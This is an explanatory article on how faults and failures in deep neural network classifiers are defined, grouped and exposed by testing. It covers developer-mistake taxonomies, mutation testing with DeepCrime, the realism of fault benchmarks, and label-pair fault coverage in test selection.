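# Fault types in deep neural networks and the tests that reveal them

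## Failures, faults and fault types

A deep neural network is a program that computes its answers from a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the answers match a collection of examples. One common kind of network, the image classifier, assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list. Testers run a classifier on pictures and look for wrong answers, and they usually find plenty. Many of these may come from one underlying weakness, so testers sort them into fault types, which are classes of wrong answers, or of the defects behind them, defined by some scheme. Researchers have proposed several schemes, and two schemes can group the same wrong answers quite differently.

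### From an image to a label

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each labeled with the digit it shows. A classifier receives each 28 by 28 image as a list of 784 pixel brightnesses. The simplest classifier computes a score for each category by multiplying every pixel by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. With ten categories, that takes 7,840 weights and 10 constants, the count that the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* in Dive into Deep Learning gives for clothing photographs of the same size. A deep network puts more layers of weights between the pixels and the scores, so that its last layer works on features such as strokes and corners instead of raw pixels.

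Scores are hard to interpret because they can be negative and need not add up to any fixed total. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the textbook's example, a classifier with three categories, cat, chicken and dog, gives a picture the scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, which softmax turns into 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The label is the category with the highest probability, here chicken. A picture with a probability of 0.99 for chicken would get the same label, so the label alone doesn't show how close the probabilities were.

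Training sets the weights automatically, using examples whose correct labels people already know. For each example, the procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. If the picture above shows a chicken, the loss is 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is 2.30. The procedure then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. On the chicken picture, one step pushes the chicken score up and the other two down. It pushes the cat score down about twice as hard as the dog score, because the network gave cat a probability of 0.21 and dog only 0.10. After many passes over the training images, the network labels most of them correctly.

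### Accuracy and the confusion matrix

Accuracy is the share of inputs the network labels correctly. Training cannot optimize it directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no labels and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation*, the loss on held-out images can rise even while accuracy is improving, if the network becomes overconfident in a few wrong labels.

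A single accuracy figure leaves out which mistakes the network makes. The confusion matrix puts them back. It is a table with a row for each true label and a column for each predicted label, and each cell counts the inputs with that combination. (Some authors swap rows and columns.) The documentation page scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix*, from a widely used Python library, has a small example with six animals:

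| | Predicted ant | Predicted bird | Predicted cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ant | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| True bird | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True cat | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, four out of six, for an accuracy of 67%. The two errors, off the diagonal, are a bird labelled cat and a cat labelled ant. The bird row shows that the classifier got the only bird wrong, which can't be seen from the accuracy alone. Each off-diagonal cell corresponds to a label pair, the true label of a failing input and the wrong label the network gave it.

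### Failure and fault

Engineers have long separated the symptom of a defect from its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), defines a failure as the event that occurs when a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 50 euros or more, but a programmer types "more than 50". That mistake is the fault. It has no effect until somebody places an order for exactly 50 euros, and every such order is a failure. The fault may cause hundreds of failures, and correcting one symbol removes them all, which confirms the diagnosis.

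A failure of a neural network is an input on which it gives a wrong output. A fault is the underlying defect that makes it fail on one or more inputs. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and it does so in the same way whether the output is right or wrong, so no line of that code is the defect. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, locate the possible faults in the training data, the definition of the model or the software framework that does the learning. They write that such faults are harder to identify because the network's decision logic is learned. Different failures can also point to different problems. In their example, a network might confuse a mule with a donkey, which looks much like it, or take a donkey for a cat because somebody has tampered with the image.

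Some failures may not come from a fault in the programmer's sense. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) states that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, since a statistical model cannot guarantee 100% accuracy. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sohn, Kang and Yoo asked whether a misbehaving network can contain a fault at all, because people introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and its developers expect some of it. They left the question open and used the word "fault" for convenience. With no explicit mistakes to document, they also had no collection of known faults to test their method on, so they created some by stopping training early, which kept those networks below 90% accuracy.

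The difference matters most in repair. Developers usually repair a network by retraining it with failing inputs added. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) warns that this takes extra data and does not always correct the intended defect. Sohn and colleagues add that it can also break answers that were right before. Retraining can change every weight at once, so if the network then classifies a troublesome group of 4s correctly, users benefit, but the result is weak evidence about what had been wrong.

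Editing the weights directly is a more targeted option. Arachne, a tool by Sohn and colleagues, selects last-layer weights that appear responsible for a wrong answer and searches for better values, while checking that a sample of correct answers stays correct. On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories, it cut the most frequent kind of misclassification by 27.5% without additional training data. But a successful patch does not identify a unique fault. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) found that different changes to one faulty model can improve it equally well. When the study counted these alternative fixes as correct diagnoses, the recall of automatic fault-finding tools (the share of accepted faults that they locate) rose, in the best case from 0.31 to 0.61. If two unrelated changes can fix the same network, what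 was wrong with it depends partly on which fix the developer tried, so the phrase "adjudged or hypothesized" describes faults in neural networks well.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) argues that counting failures instead of faults is misleading, because many mispredictions have the same cause and a test set that exposes one problem repeatedly wastes the tester's budget. One of the networks studied, a small digit classifier called LeNet-5, had an accuracy of 87.85% on MNIST, which is low for LeNet-5, since it can reach about 99%. It failed on 1,215 of the 10,000 test images, and on 9,270 images when failures on training images are included. An algorithm that groups similar inputs sorted these failures into 85 clusters, leaving out a small number that fitted nowhere. The researchers treated each cluster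 as one fault, so an average fault accounts for about a hundred failures. The 85 is an estimate that depends on the grouping method, and nobody has an independent list of the network's faults to check it against.

In newer systems such as AI research agents, which answer open-ended questions in several stages, it is also hard to determine directly whether two failures come from distinct defects. *EMBERS* (2026), a method for testing these agents, therefore uses observable signs, such as which starting question each failing question was developed from.

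### Test generators and the labelling problem

Deciding that an output is wrong requires knowing the correct one. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, write the condition for a failing test as f(x) ≠ O(x), where f(x) is the label the network predicts for the input x and O is an oracle that returns the correct label for any input. No such oracle is available, and if one were, there would be no reason to train a network. People label the inputs instead, which quickly becomes expensive. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, note that a single data set may need several experts to make sure that the labels are right. They propose test selection, which means choosing a small part of a large unlabelled pool and labelling only that.

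Test generators, programs that make new test inputs, reduce the need for human labelling. They usually work by altering a seed, an existing input that the network normally classifies correctly. The altered copy keeps the seed's label, so nobody has to label it. For example, a 7 with a few pixels brightened is still a 7, so if the network's answer switches to 1, the generator can record a failure. To compare generators, *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) took 100 correctly classified seeds and had each method produce 10,000 tests from each one, or a million tests per method from 100 labelled images.

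The saving depends on the assumption that the alteration doesn't change the label. Tiny changes make this assumption safe, but the tests can then reveal only sensitivity to tiny changes. Dunn and colleagues wanted to vary the shape, position and colour of objects, so they altered images inside a generative model, a network trained to produce new pictures. In their earlier experiments, human participants judged that around 80% of the tests made this way kept the seed's label. For the other 20% or so, a changed answer from the network being tested might not be a failure.

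*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) counts any change from the seed's prediction as a failure, and states that this measures the stability of the network's decisions, not their correctness. Under that rule, if an alteration turns a 7 into a genuine 1 and the network answers 1, the failure count still goes up. *VLTest* (2026), which tests models that take images and text together, uses a second model in place of a human judge. This model compares each altered input with its seed and rules that the expected answer is unchanged, that it has changed, or that the input no longer makes sense. It may also abstain. It does not see the tested model's output while making this ruling, so the output cannot influence the ruling. The judge can still make mistakes, and these end up in the count.

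### Twelve failing digits

In an invented example, a tester runs a digit classifier and collects twelve failures, all with undisputed correct labels. Five are 4s that the network classified as 9s. Three of these have closed tops, which make them look like 9s, and the other two have very thin strokes. Four are 7s classified as 1s, all with thin strokes. Two are 9s classified as 4s, with loops left open at the top. The last is a 3 classified as an 8, drawn with a stroke so thick that the gaps on its left side are nearly filled in.

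| True digit → predicted digit | Closed top | Thin strokes | Open top | Thick stroke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 → 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 → 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 → 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

Sorting the failures by label pair (the rows) gives four fault types, with 5, 4, 2 and 1 failures. Sorting them by visible cause (the columns) also gives four, with 3, 6, 2 and 1, so reporting only "four fault types" would not distinguish between the two groupings. The open 9s and the thick 3 form the same groups either way, but the two thin 4s belong with the closed-top 4s by label pair and with the thin 7s by visible cause.

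How the tester groups failures affects what they do next. Suppose there is only enough money to collect new training images for the largest type. Grouping by label pair makes that type 4 predicted as 9, so the tester collects more 4s of every sort, and the thin 7s probably keep failing. Grouping by visible cause makes it thin strokes, so the tester collects thin digits of every kind, perhaps including 2s and 5s that have not failed yet. The second plan relies on a guess that thin strokes cause the failures. A person notices thin strokes in the 7s, but the network may be failing on them for another reason, such as a slant that was rare in the training images, in which case adding thin 2s would not help with the 7s.

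Failures can also be sorted in ways other than by row or column. Researchers sort them by the developer's mistake that produced the weakness, by label pair, by clusters of similar failing inputs that an algorithm finds, and by categories that human reviewers assign. If this developer's one mistake was to stop training too early, sorting by mistake would put all twelve digits into a single type. A tester needs to know which sorting, if any, reveals the network's weaknesses and so helps predict which images will fail next and what to change to prevent those failures.

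## Types defined by the developer's mistake

This scheme classifies faults by the developer's mistake, such as training for too short a time or supplying badly labelled examples, rather than by the images the network gets wrong. Programmers have long classified ordinary bugs this way because once they know the kind of mistake, they usually know where to look for the repair. In a neural network the mistake happens before or during training, and a tester usually sees only its results.

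### A catalogue of mistakes

Much later work builds on the list of faults that Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) published in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They read 1,059 items in which developers reported or fixed problems. These were 477 Stack Overflow discussions and 582 GitHub bug reports and code changes, all involving TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the most popular frameworks for building neural networks. At least two of the researchers looked for the root cause of each problem, and they stopped when a new round of reading added no new broad categories. Only 149 of the items described a mistake specific to deep learning.

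Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners then added 226 descriptions of mistakes. Together the two sources gave 375 instances of 92 fault types, grouped under five top-level categories.

| Category | What the developer gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's structure, such as its type, layers or activation functions | A team assumed it needed at least four layers in each half of its network, and got better results with half as many |
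| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type or format of the arrays of numbers (tensors) that pass through the network | A developer loaded images with the colour channels first instead of last, and the program ran without complaint |
| Training | The training data, its preparation, the loss function or the training settings | A learning rate wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 changed accuracy by up to 10 to 15% |
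| GPU usage | The handling of the graphics processors that do the arithmetic | A program transfers data to the processor incorrectly |
| API | The calls to the framework's ready-made functions | A developer leaves out a necessary call or puts it in the wrong place |

The mistakes found on Stack Overflow and GitHub differed considerably from those described in the interviews. The most common mistake on the websites was a wrong tensor shape, with 21 cases against 5 in the interviews. Interviewees talked more about data, and mentioned too little training data 14 times, while the websites had no cases of it. Without the interviews, 27 of the 92 types would be missing. The interviewees who regularly answered questions on Stack Overflow agreed that the questions there do not fully represent the problems developers meet at work.

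To check the list, Humbatova and colleagues asked 21 other developers whether they had met the mistakes in 15 of its categories. For 13 of the 15, at least half of the developers had. The most common was poor training data, which 95% had met, and the least common was a missing, redundant or wrong layer, which 24% had met. Of those who had met problems with training data, 78% said that finding and fixing them took a lot of effort, while nobody said so of wrong tensor shapes. The survey is good evidence that these mistakes happen in practice. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because there were few respondents and 13 of them were the researchers' own contacts. Seven respondents suggested additions, but none of these was both specific to deep learning and missing from the list.

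### From a mistake to a mutant

A list of developers' mistakes can also be used to make faulty networks on purpose. For decades, engineers have made many copies of an ordinary program, planted one small error in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and run their tests on the copies. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the tests kill it if they detect the error. *DeepMutation* (2018), which proposes testing neural networks in the same way, defines the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the total number of mutants. A low score suggests that the tests would miss real errors too.

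Early mutants of neural networks had little to do with real mistakes. Humbatova and colleagues compared the available ways of making mutants with the 92 fault types in their taxonomy, and only six types had a counterpart. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) therefore built *DeepCrime*, a tool that plants errors drawn from the taxonomy and two other collections of bugs. They left out mistakes that crash the program, because any test would reveal those, and identified 35 kinds of error to plant, 24 of which the tool can make.

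One of DeepCrime's 24 fault types is a learning rate that is too low. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so a network trained at a very low rate may learn little before training ends. Suppose a program correctly trains a digit classifier at a rate of 0.010. DeepCrime creates a faulty copy of the program, called a mutant, by changing the rate in the source code to a smaller value, such as 0.005. It trains the original and the mutant 20 times each, because training the same program twice gives slightly different networks, and measures each network's accuracy on the test images. The test images kill the mutant, meaning they reveal the fault, if the difference in mean accuracy between the two groups is at least half a standard deviation and would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

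DeepCrime repeats this for other rates, halving the range each time, until it has roughly located the mildest reduction that the images can detect. It does the same with the training images, to which the network should be most sensitive. The mutation score for this mistake is then

MS = |K_test ∩ K_train| / |K_train|,

where K_test and K_train are the sets of altered settings that the test images and the training images kill. If the training images kill every rate up to 0.008 and the test images only those up to 0.006, the score is 0.006 / 0.008, or 0.75. (The numbers are invented.) The overall score is the average over all kinds of planted error. The computation is expensive: in experiments on five systems, Humbatova and colleagues had to train networks 13,400 times.

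The score reflects the quality of the tests. On MNIST, the full set of 10,000 test images scored 1.00, while a weakened set of the 4,813 images that the network classified with complete confidence scored 0.12. Test generators can also target the score directly. *DeepMetis* (2021), which adds inputs to a test set, improved the set's ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. But a mutant is killed when average accuracy falls, so the score measures whether a test set as a whole detects a mistake and does not link particular failing images to particular mistakes.

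### How real the faults and the mutants are

Researchers also use mutants in place of real faults when they evaluate repair tools, as in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025). This makes sense only if mutants resemble real faults, and checking that requires real faults to compare them with. Several research groups have published benchmarks of real faults, which contain faulty programs and their corrected versions.

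Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined five fault benchmarks in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, which first appeared in 2024 and was revised in October 2026. Of the 490 faults they started with, they discarded 185 for reasons such as dead links, duplication, or being how-to questions rather than faults. They compared each of the remaining 305 with the original post or code change, checking whether the faulty code matched, whether the fix matched, whether the training data were the original data, and whether those data were realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions.

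One case shows how the mismatches arise. A Stack Overflow user asked why a digit classifier had an accuracy of only 10%, no better than guessing. The accepted answer pointed out that the program rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, probably because of a typo. Correcting this raised the accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's "fixed" version includes this correction, but it also changes the activation functions of two layers and the number of images per training step, which nobody in the discussion had suggested. Because of these extra changes, a tool trained on the two programs would learn about mistakes the developer never made.

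The 15.4% figure is somewhat harsh because nearly half of the faults (142 of 305) come from one benchmark devoted to tensor shapes, where the content of the training data hardly matters. Only one of those 142 met all four conditions. Without that benchmark, the share is 46 of 163, or 28%. Even so, most of the faults are partly reconstructions, and reproducing them is difficult. The researchers tried to run 90 faults, waiving the data conditions for those involving tensor shapes, and succeeded with 49.

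*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) used the benchmarks because nobody has a month-by-month record of what developers did, which would be better evidence. The study selected 86 faults that the researchers could run, 67 in training programs and 19 in training data, and made two kinds of mutant from the corrected version of each. DeepCrime introduced mistakes before training. An older tool, DeepMutation++, altered the weights or layers of trained networks, which is at least 60 times faster but doesn't correspond to any mistake a developer would make.

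Ahmed and colleagues then asked whether a mutant and the real fault fail on the same images. They trained every version five times. For each test image they computed a killing probability, the share of the five trainings in which the correct network got the image right and the faulty one got it wrong. Two measures compare these probabilities. Coupling strength is the part of the mutant's failures that the real fault shares:

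CS = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m,

where m and f are the killing probabilities of an image for the mutant and for the real fault, and the sums run over all test images. Overlap divides the same shared part by everything on which either of them fails:

IoU = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f).

In an example with three images, a mutant fails with probabilities 1, 0.6 and 0, and the real fault causes failures with probabilities 1, 0.2 and 0.8. The smaller probabilities for each image add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2. Coupling divides this by the mutant's total, giving 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. Overlap divides it by the sum of the larger probabilities, giving only 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5, because the mutant never fails on the third image and the real fault usually causes a failure there.

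Mutants made before training resembled real faults more closely than those made afterwards, with the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64. Ties were counted in their favor, which slightly inflates these figures. The resemblance was still modest. For most of the kinds of error that DeepCrime plants, the median coupling was between 0.5 and 0.6 and the median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25, so a typical mutant and the real fault it stands in for fail on mostly different images. The match was worst for faults in the training data, where overlap stayed below 0.4. Developers in the 2019 survey reported the most trouble with training data.

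Weaknesses in the benchmarks also affect both numbers. Twenty-five of the 86 faults come from the DeepFD benchmark, and when Jahangirova and colleagues checked 36 DeepFD faults, only two met their four conditions. Some of the "real" faults in the comparison are therefore partly invented, and it is still uncertain how mutants compare with faults exactly as developers made them.

A fault in the benchmarks can fit more than one type in the taxonomy. Of the faults that Jahangirova and colleagues analysed, 38% combined several mistakes, and one combined 13. A network with a wrong loss function, a wrong activation function and too few training passes belongs to three fault types, and the taxonomy does not identify which mistake caused a given wrong answer. Existing mutation tools insert one mistake at a time, so they cannot imitate such cases.

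*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) sorts mistakes into seven categories: hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), loss function, activation function, layers, optimiser, weight initialisation and regularisation (measures against memorising the training data). An automatic tool can learn seven categories more easily than 92, but these seven leave out mistakes in the training data.

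### From the wrong outputs back to the mistake

The scheme's value to a tester depends on whether the wrong outputs reveal the mistake. Some mistakes produce no wrong outputs. Jahan planted errors in 38 programs taken from Stack Overflow and recorded 5,542 training runs. Of these, 562 crashed before completing one pass through the training data. In another 219, the loss rose above a million, nearly always during the first pass. A developer notices these failures long before anyone tests the network.

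Mistakes that let training finish do varying amounts of damage. In their DeepCrime experiments, Humbatova and colleagues measured the share of training inputs that the original network got right and the mutant got wrong, averaged over the settings they tried. Three of their systems were a digit classifier, a program that recognises speakers from their voices, and one that steers a simulated car:

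| Planted mistake | Digits | Speakers | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of training passes | 0.5% | 2.9% | 10.8% |
| Some training data missing | 3.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Wrong labels on part of one class | 3.4% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Wrong loss function | 1.0% | 79.4% | 65.4% |

The wrong loss function ruined the speaker recogniser but barely hurt the digit classifier. Whether a given type of fault lowers accuracy everywhere or only a little therefore depends on the network and the data.

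A small percentage can also reflect either a broad weakness or a narrow one. On MNIST, 0.5% is about 300 training images. These might be untidy digits of every kind, which would mean the network is slightly worse at everything, or they might all be thin 7s, which would mean it has a specific blind spot. The table doesn't distinguish these cases. Some mistakes should be more likely than others to leave a blind spot. If a developer's helpers labelled many 7s as 1s, the network has learned to classify some 7s as 1s, and the failures should be concentrated in that label pair. If training stopped too early, the failures would probably be spread more widely, over whatever the network had not yet learned. These are reasonable guesses about tendencies, and a tester who sees failures concentrated on 7s would be right to inspect the labels of the 7s first.

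The guess can easily be wrong, because one mistake can produce many patterns of failure. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so the same wrong setting gives a different network each time. DeepCrime therefore trains each version 20 times. Mutants made by altering a network after training vary too. *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two digit classifiers were trained with identical code and then altered in the same way, by inverting the activation of some neurons. The accuracies of the altered networks differed by 63 percentage points, and on 66% of the training images one was right and the other wrong. Even when a single network was altered twice in the same way, the accuracies differed by 44 points, because the tool picks the neurons at random. No developer would make such a drastic alteration, so these figures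 overstate the effect of ordinary mistakes.

One pattern can also have many causes. If a network fails on thin 7s, as in the twelve-digit example, the cause may be too few thin 7s in the training set, mislabelled thin 7s, training that ended early, or a layer too small to pick up faint strokes. The taxonomy classifies these four causes separately, but the failing images would look the same.

Experiments support this. DeepCrime created one mutant of the steering program by giving wrong labels to 18.75% of the examples in one range of steering angles. This mutant was hard to detect, and the inputs that exposed it also tended to expose almost all of the other 39 mutants that the tests could kill, whatever mistake lay behind them. Those inputs are therefore little help in telling the mistakes apart.

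Ahmed and colleagues found that removing the validation set, the held-out examples with which developers monitor training, had one of the highest median couplings to real faults, about 0.6, of any planted error. Yet none of the 86 real faults was a mistake about validation, and in the DeepCrime experiments this change had never lowered accuracy enough for the tests to kill it on any of the five systems. The most likely explanation is that almost any retraining can cause a network to misclassify some borderline images. These images are misclassified under many different faults, so two networks can fail on the same images without containing the same mistake. Ahmed and colleagues leave open whether their most realistic mutants succeed because they contain the same kind of mistake as the real fault or because a different mistake has similar effects.

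Jahan tried to identify the mistake automatically from the training records instead of the wrong outputs. A simple classifier received summaries of the first five passes of each run, including how fast the loss was falling and how accuracy was changing, and chose between four types of mistake: layer, hyperparameter, loss function and optimiser. Guessing would score 0.25. The classifier scored 0.469 when it had already seen other runs of the same program. On programs it had never seen, it scored 0.279, with an uncertainty range that includes 0.25.

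Much of the apparent skill came from recognising the program. From the same summaries, a classifier identified which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time. When Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, which removes any link between the record and the mistake, accuracy on a six-type version of the task fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. Detecting a serious problem was far easier than identifying its cause. After a single pass, a classifier for exploding losses ranked an unstable run from an unseen program above a stable one about 98% of the time.

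A tester's problem is slightly different. A tester has individual failing images, which Jahan's classifier did not, and usually has no training record. The classifier was also deliberately simple, and all the mistakes were artificial. But the training record is closer to the developer's mistake than the test results are, and it was almost no use for naming the mistake in a new program. A few hundred misread digits alone would probably not do much better.

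People who can read the training code can find the mistake more easily. The Stack Overflow user whose classifier scored 10% did not need to sort the misread digits, because the faulty line was in the posted code. The taxonomy works well as a checklist for people with the code, particularly for data problems, which developers find hard to track down. A tester without the code would need a record of which mistakes tend to cause failures on which kinds of input. According to *TopoMap* (2025), which presents a way to divide a network's test inputs into regions by their features, no existing study of deep learning faults had tried to describe the regions where a fault causes failures.

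## Types defined by the true label and the wrong one

A tester with no access to the training code still knows two things about every labelled failure: what the input shows and what the network called it. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Test Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, defined the fault type of a failing input as this label pair:

Fault type(x) = (true label of x → predicted label of x).

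Every 7 that the network calls a 1 has the type 7 → 1, whatever the image looks like. The reverse mistake, 1 → 7, is a separate type. With k classes there are k(k − 1) types, because each true label can be paired with k − 1 wrong ones. Ten digits therefore give 90 types, one for each off-diagonal cell of the confusion matrix. Some researchers put the predicted label first. In *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023), for example, 9 → 4 means a 4 that the network calls a 9.

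### Coverage rate and area under the curve

Researchers mostly use label pairs to compare methods of test selection. In another study by the same group, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, define the fault type coverage rate as

FTCR = (number of types among the selected inputs) / (number of types among all the candidates).

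The denominator counts only the types that occur in the pool, not all 90, because no method can find a type that the pool lacks. For example, a pool may contain no 0 that the network classifies as a 7.

The twelve failing digits from the first section have four label pairs. If a tester picks two 4s classified as 9, one 7 classified as 1 and one 9 classified as 4 from this pool, the selection covers three of the four types, a rate of 75%. The rate would be about 3% if it were measured against all 90 possible label pairs.

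The rate does not depend on the order in which the types turn up, but order matters to a tester who may run out of money before finishing. Researchers therefore plot the number of types found against the number of tests and divide the area under that curve by the area under the best possible one. If the tester labels both 4s first, the running count of types is 1, 1, 2, 3, which adds up to 7. A perfect order would give 1, 2, 3, 4, which adds up to 10, so the score is 0.7. If the second 4 comes last, the same four images give 1, 2, 3, 3, which adds up to 9, so the score rises to 0.9 although the final coverage is the same.

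Both scores require the true label of every image in the pool. That works for an experiment on a public data set, but a tester with a million unlabelled photographs can't calculate either score.

### Selecting tests without labels

Selecting tests runs into the same problem. A method that looks for new label pairs has to choose images before anyone has labelled them, so it has the predicted label in each pair but not the true one. ATS, Gao and colleagues' method, uses the network's output probabilities as a substitute. As Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe it, ATS maps the probabilities to intervals that form patterns, and it prefers tests that add a new pattern and about which the network is uncertain. It is adaptive because each choice depends on the tests already selected. Testers of ordinary programs have long worked this way, since failing inputs tend to lie close together and a second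 test nearby reveals little.

Suppose a network labels three images 9. It gives the first a probability of 0.55 for 9 and 0.40 for 4, and the second 0.52 for 9 and 0.43 for 4. For the third, the runner-up is 7. Once ATS has selected the first image, it favours the third over the second, because the second's probabilities are almost the same as the first's. If all three predictions are wrong and the runner-up is the true label each time, the first two images share the type 4 → 9 and the third is 7 → 9, so ATS has covered both types with two images, without using any labels. The runner-up doesn't indicate the fault type when it is not the true label, or when the network is so confident in a wrong label that there is hardly a runner-up.

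The computation needed to find the patterns also grows with the cube of the number of classes, according to *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023), which found ATS too slow for a data set with 100 classes. Going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies the computation by about a thousand.

Gao and colleagues tested ATS on four networks and four data sets. They compared it mainly with neuron coverage methods, which measure how much of a network's internal activation range a test set exercises. ATS beat every other method at both finding failures and choosing images for retraining, but neuron coverage turned out to be a weak baseline.

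### How the methods score

Huang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2023. They altered each test image in one of seven ways (shifting, rotating, scaling, shearing, or changing the contrast, brightness or sharpness) and kept its original label. They then used each method to select up to 20% of the altered images. Their own method alters each candidate again, adds up how much the outputs of the network's most sensitive neurons change, and selects the images with the largest totals. DeepGini, a popular alternative, uses only the final probabilities. It computes 1 − Σp², which is high when the network spreads its probability over several labels. The result is 0.47 for the chicken picture in the first section, which has probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, and about 0.02 for a picture with 0.99 on one label.

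The table gives the area under the coverage curve, in percent, for four of the eight combinations of dataset and network, and the average over all eight. Fashion-MNIST contains photographs of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Method | MNIST, LeNet-5 | Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | SVHN, LeNet-5 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron sensitivity | 91.6 | 72.1 | 77.3 | 98.2 | 86.0 |
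| DeepGini | 85.3 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 91.5 | 79.5 |
| ATS | 84.0 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| Random selection | 65.4 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 90.0 | 74.1 |
| Distance-based surprise | 56.5 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 63.8 | 65.4 |
| Neuron activation coverage | 55.5 | 46.7 | 58.8 | 69.8 | 56.9 |

Random selection does surprisingly well, beating neuron activation coverage in all eight settings and ATS in the last three in the table. On CIFAR-10, 56% of the first tenth of the images that ATS chose were failures, against 31% for random selection, yet the random images covered more label pairs. This is probably because the images a network is unsure about cluster along the borders between a few pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, while random selection draws from all regions. Counting only failures would have missed this difference, which is the best argument for counting label pairs.

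Neuron sensitivity was the only method that beat random selection every time. Its margin on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20 was half a point, though, and a different random draw could easily reverse that.

Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, later reached nearly the opposite conclusion about surprise-based methods, which favour inputs unlike the training data. They used adversarial inputs, which are images slightly altered by an attack program to make the network fail. Their own method trains a small copy of the network, makes mutants of the copy, and picks the images on which many mutants change their answer. They scored it against nine other test selection methods in 24 comparisons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Either kernel density estimation (KDE) or distance-based surprise (DSA), both surprise-based methods, covered the most types in 18 of the 24. KDE prefers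 images in sparse regions of the training data, and DSA had done worse than random selection in seven of Huang and colleagues' eight settings.

Six of these scores are above 1, the highest 1.036, although a ratio to the best possible curve cannot exceed 1. Either the researchers calculated the maximum differently, or those cells contain an error that may also affect the other scores. In the text, the researchers also rank the new method third for diversity, behind KDE and DSA, but DeepGini scored higher than it in 17 of the 24 comparisons. The different pools may explain part of the disagreement about DSA, since adversarial images and rotated images differ from the training data in different ways. Nobody has yet run both experiments on the same images.

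Rahman and Eisty's other results raise the question of whether covering more label pairs is useful. In one comparison on MNIST, KDE scored 0.95 for covering types, against 0.37 for random selection, but it scored 0.18 against 0.87 on their measure of how many failures a selection contains. KDE found fewer failures than random selection in all 24 comparisons. DSA covered more types than random selection in 20 of them, but retraining on its choices improved accuracy less than retraining on random ones in 21. DSA usually found fewer failures too, so this doesn't prove that variety is useless for repair, but it does show that a poor set of tests can have a high type score.

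### Fault types with a hundred classes

The newest of these methods, from *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares the finished network with copies saved during training. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point, and these points spread out evenly, which is called neural collapse. Liu and colleagues choose 30 copies that differ in how evenly their classes are spread. For every test image, they measure how far each copy's probabilities are from those of the finished network, as half the sum of the absolute differences. If an earlier copy gave a 4 the probabilities 0.7 for 4 and 0.3 for 9, and the finished network gives 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is 0.3. Images with a large average distance are tested first, and so are images whose two highest probabilities are close together. A tester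 who has only the finished network can't use the method, because it needs the saved copies.

With a budget of 5% of the test images, which is 500 images for the data sets below, the method found these numbers of label pairs:

| Data set and network | Classes | Possible types | Accuracy | Types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 10 | 90 | 99.2% | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 90 | 95.5% | 57 |
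| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 100 | 9,900 | 78.9% | 374 |
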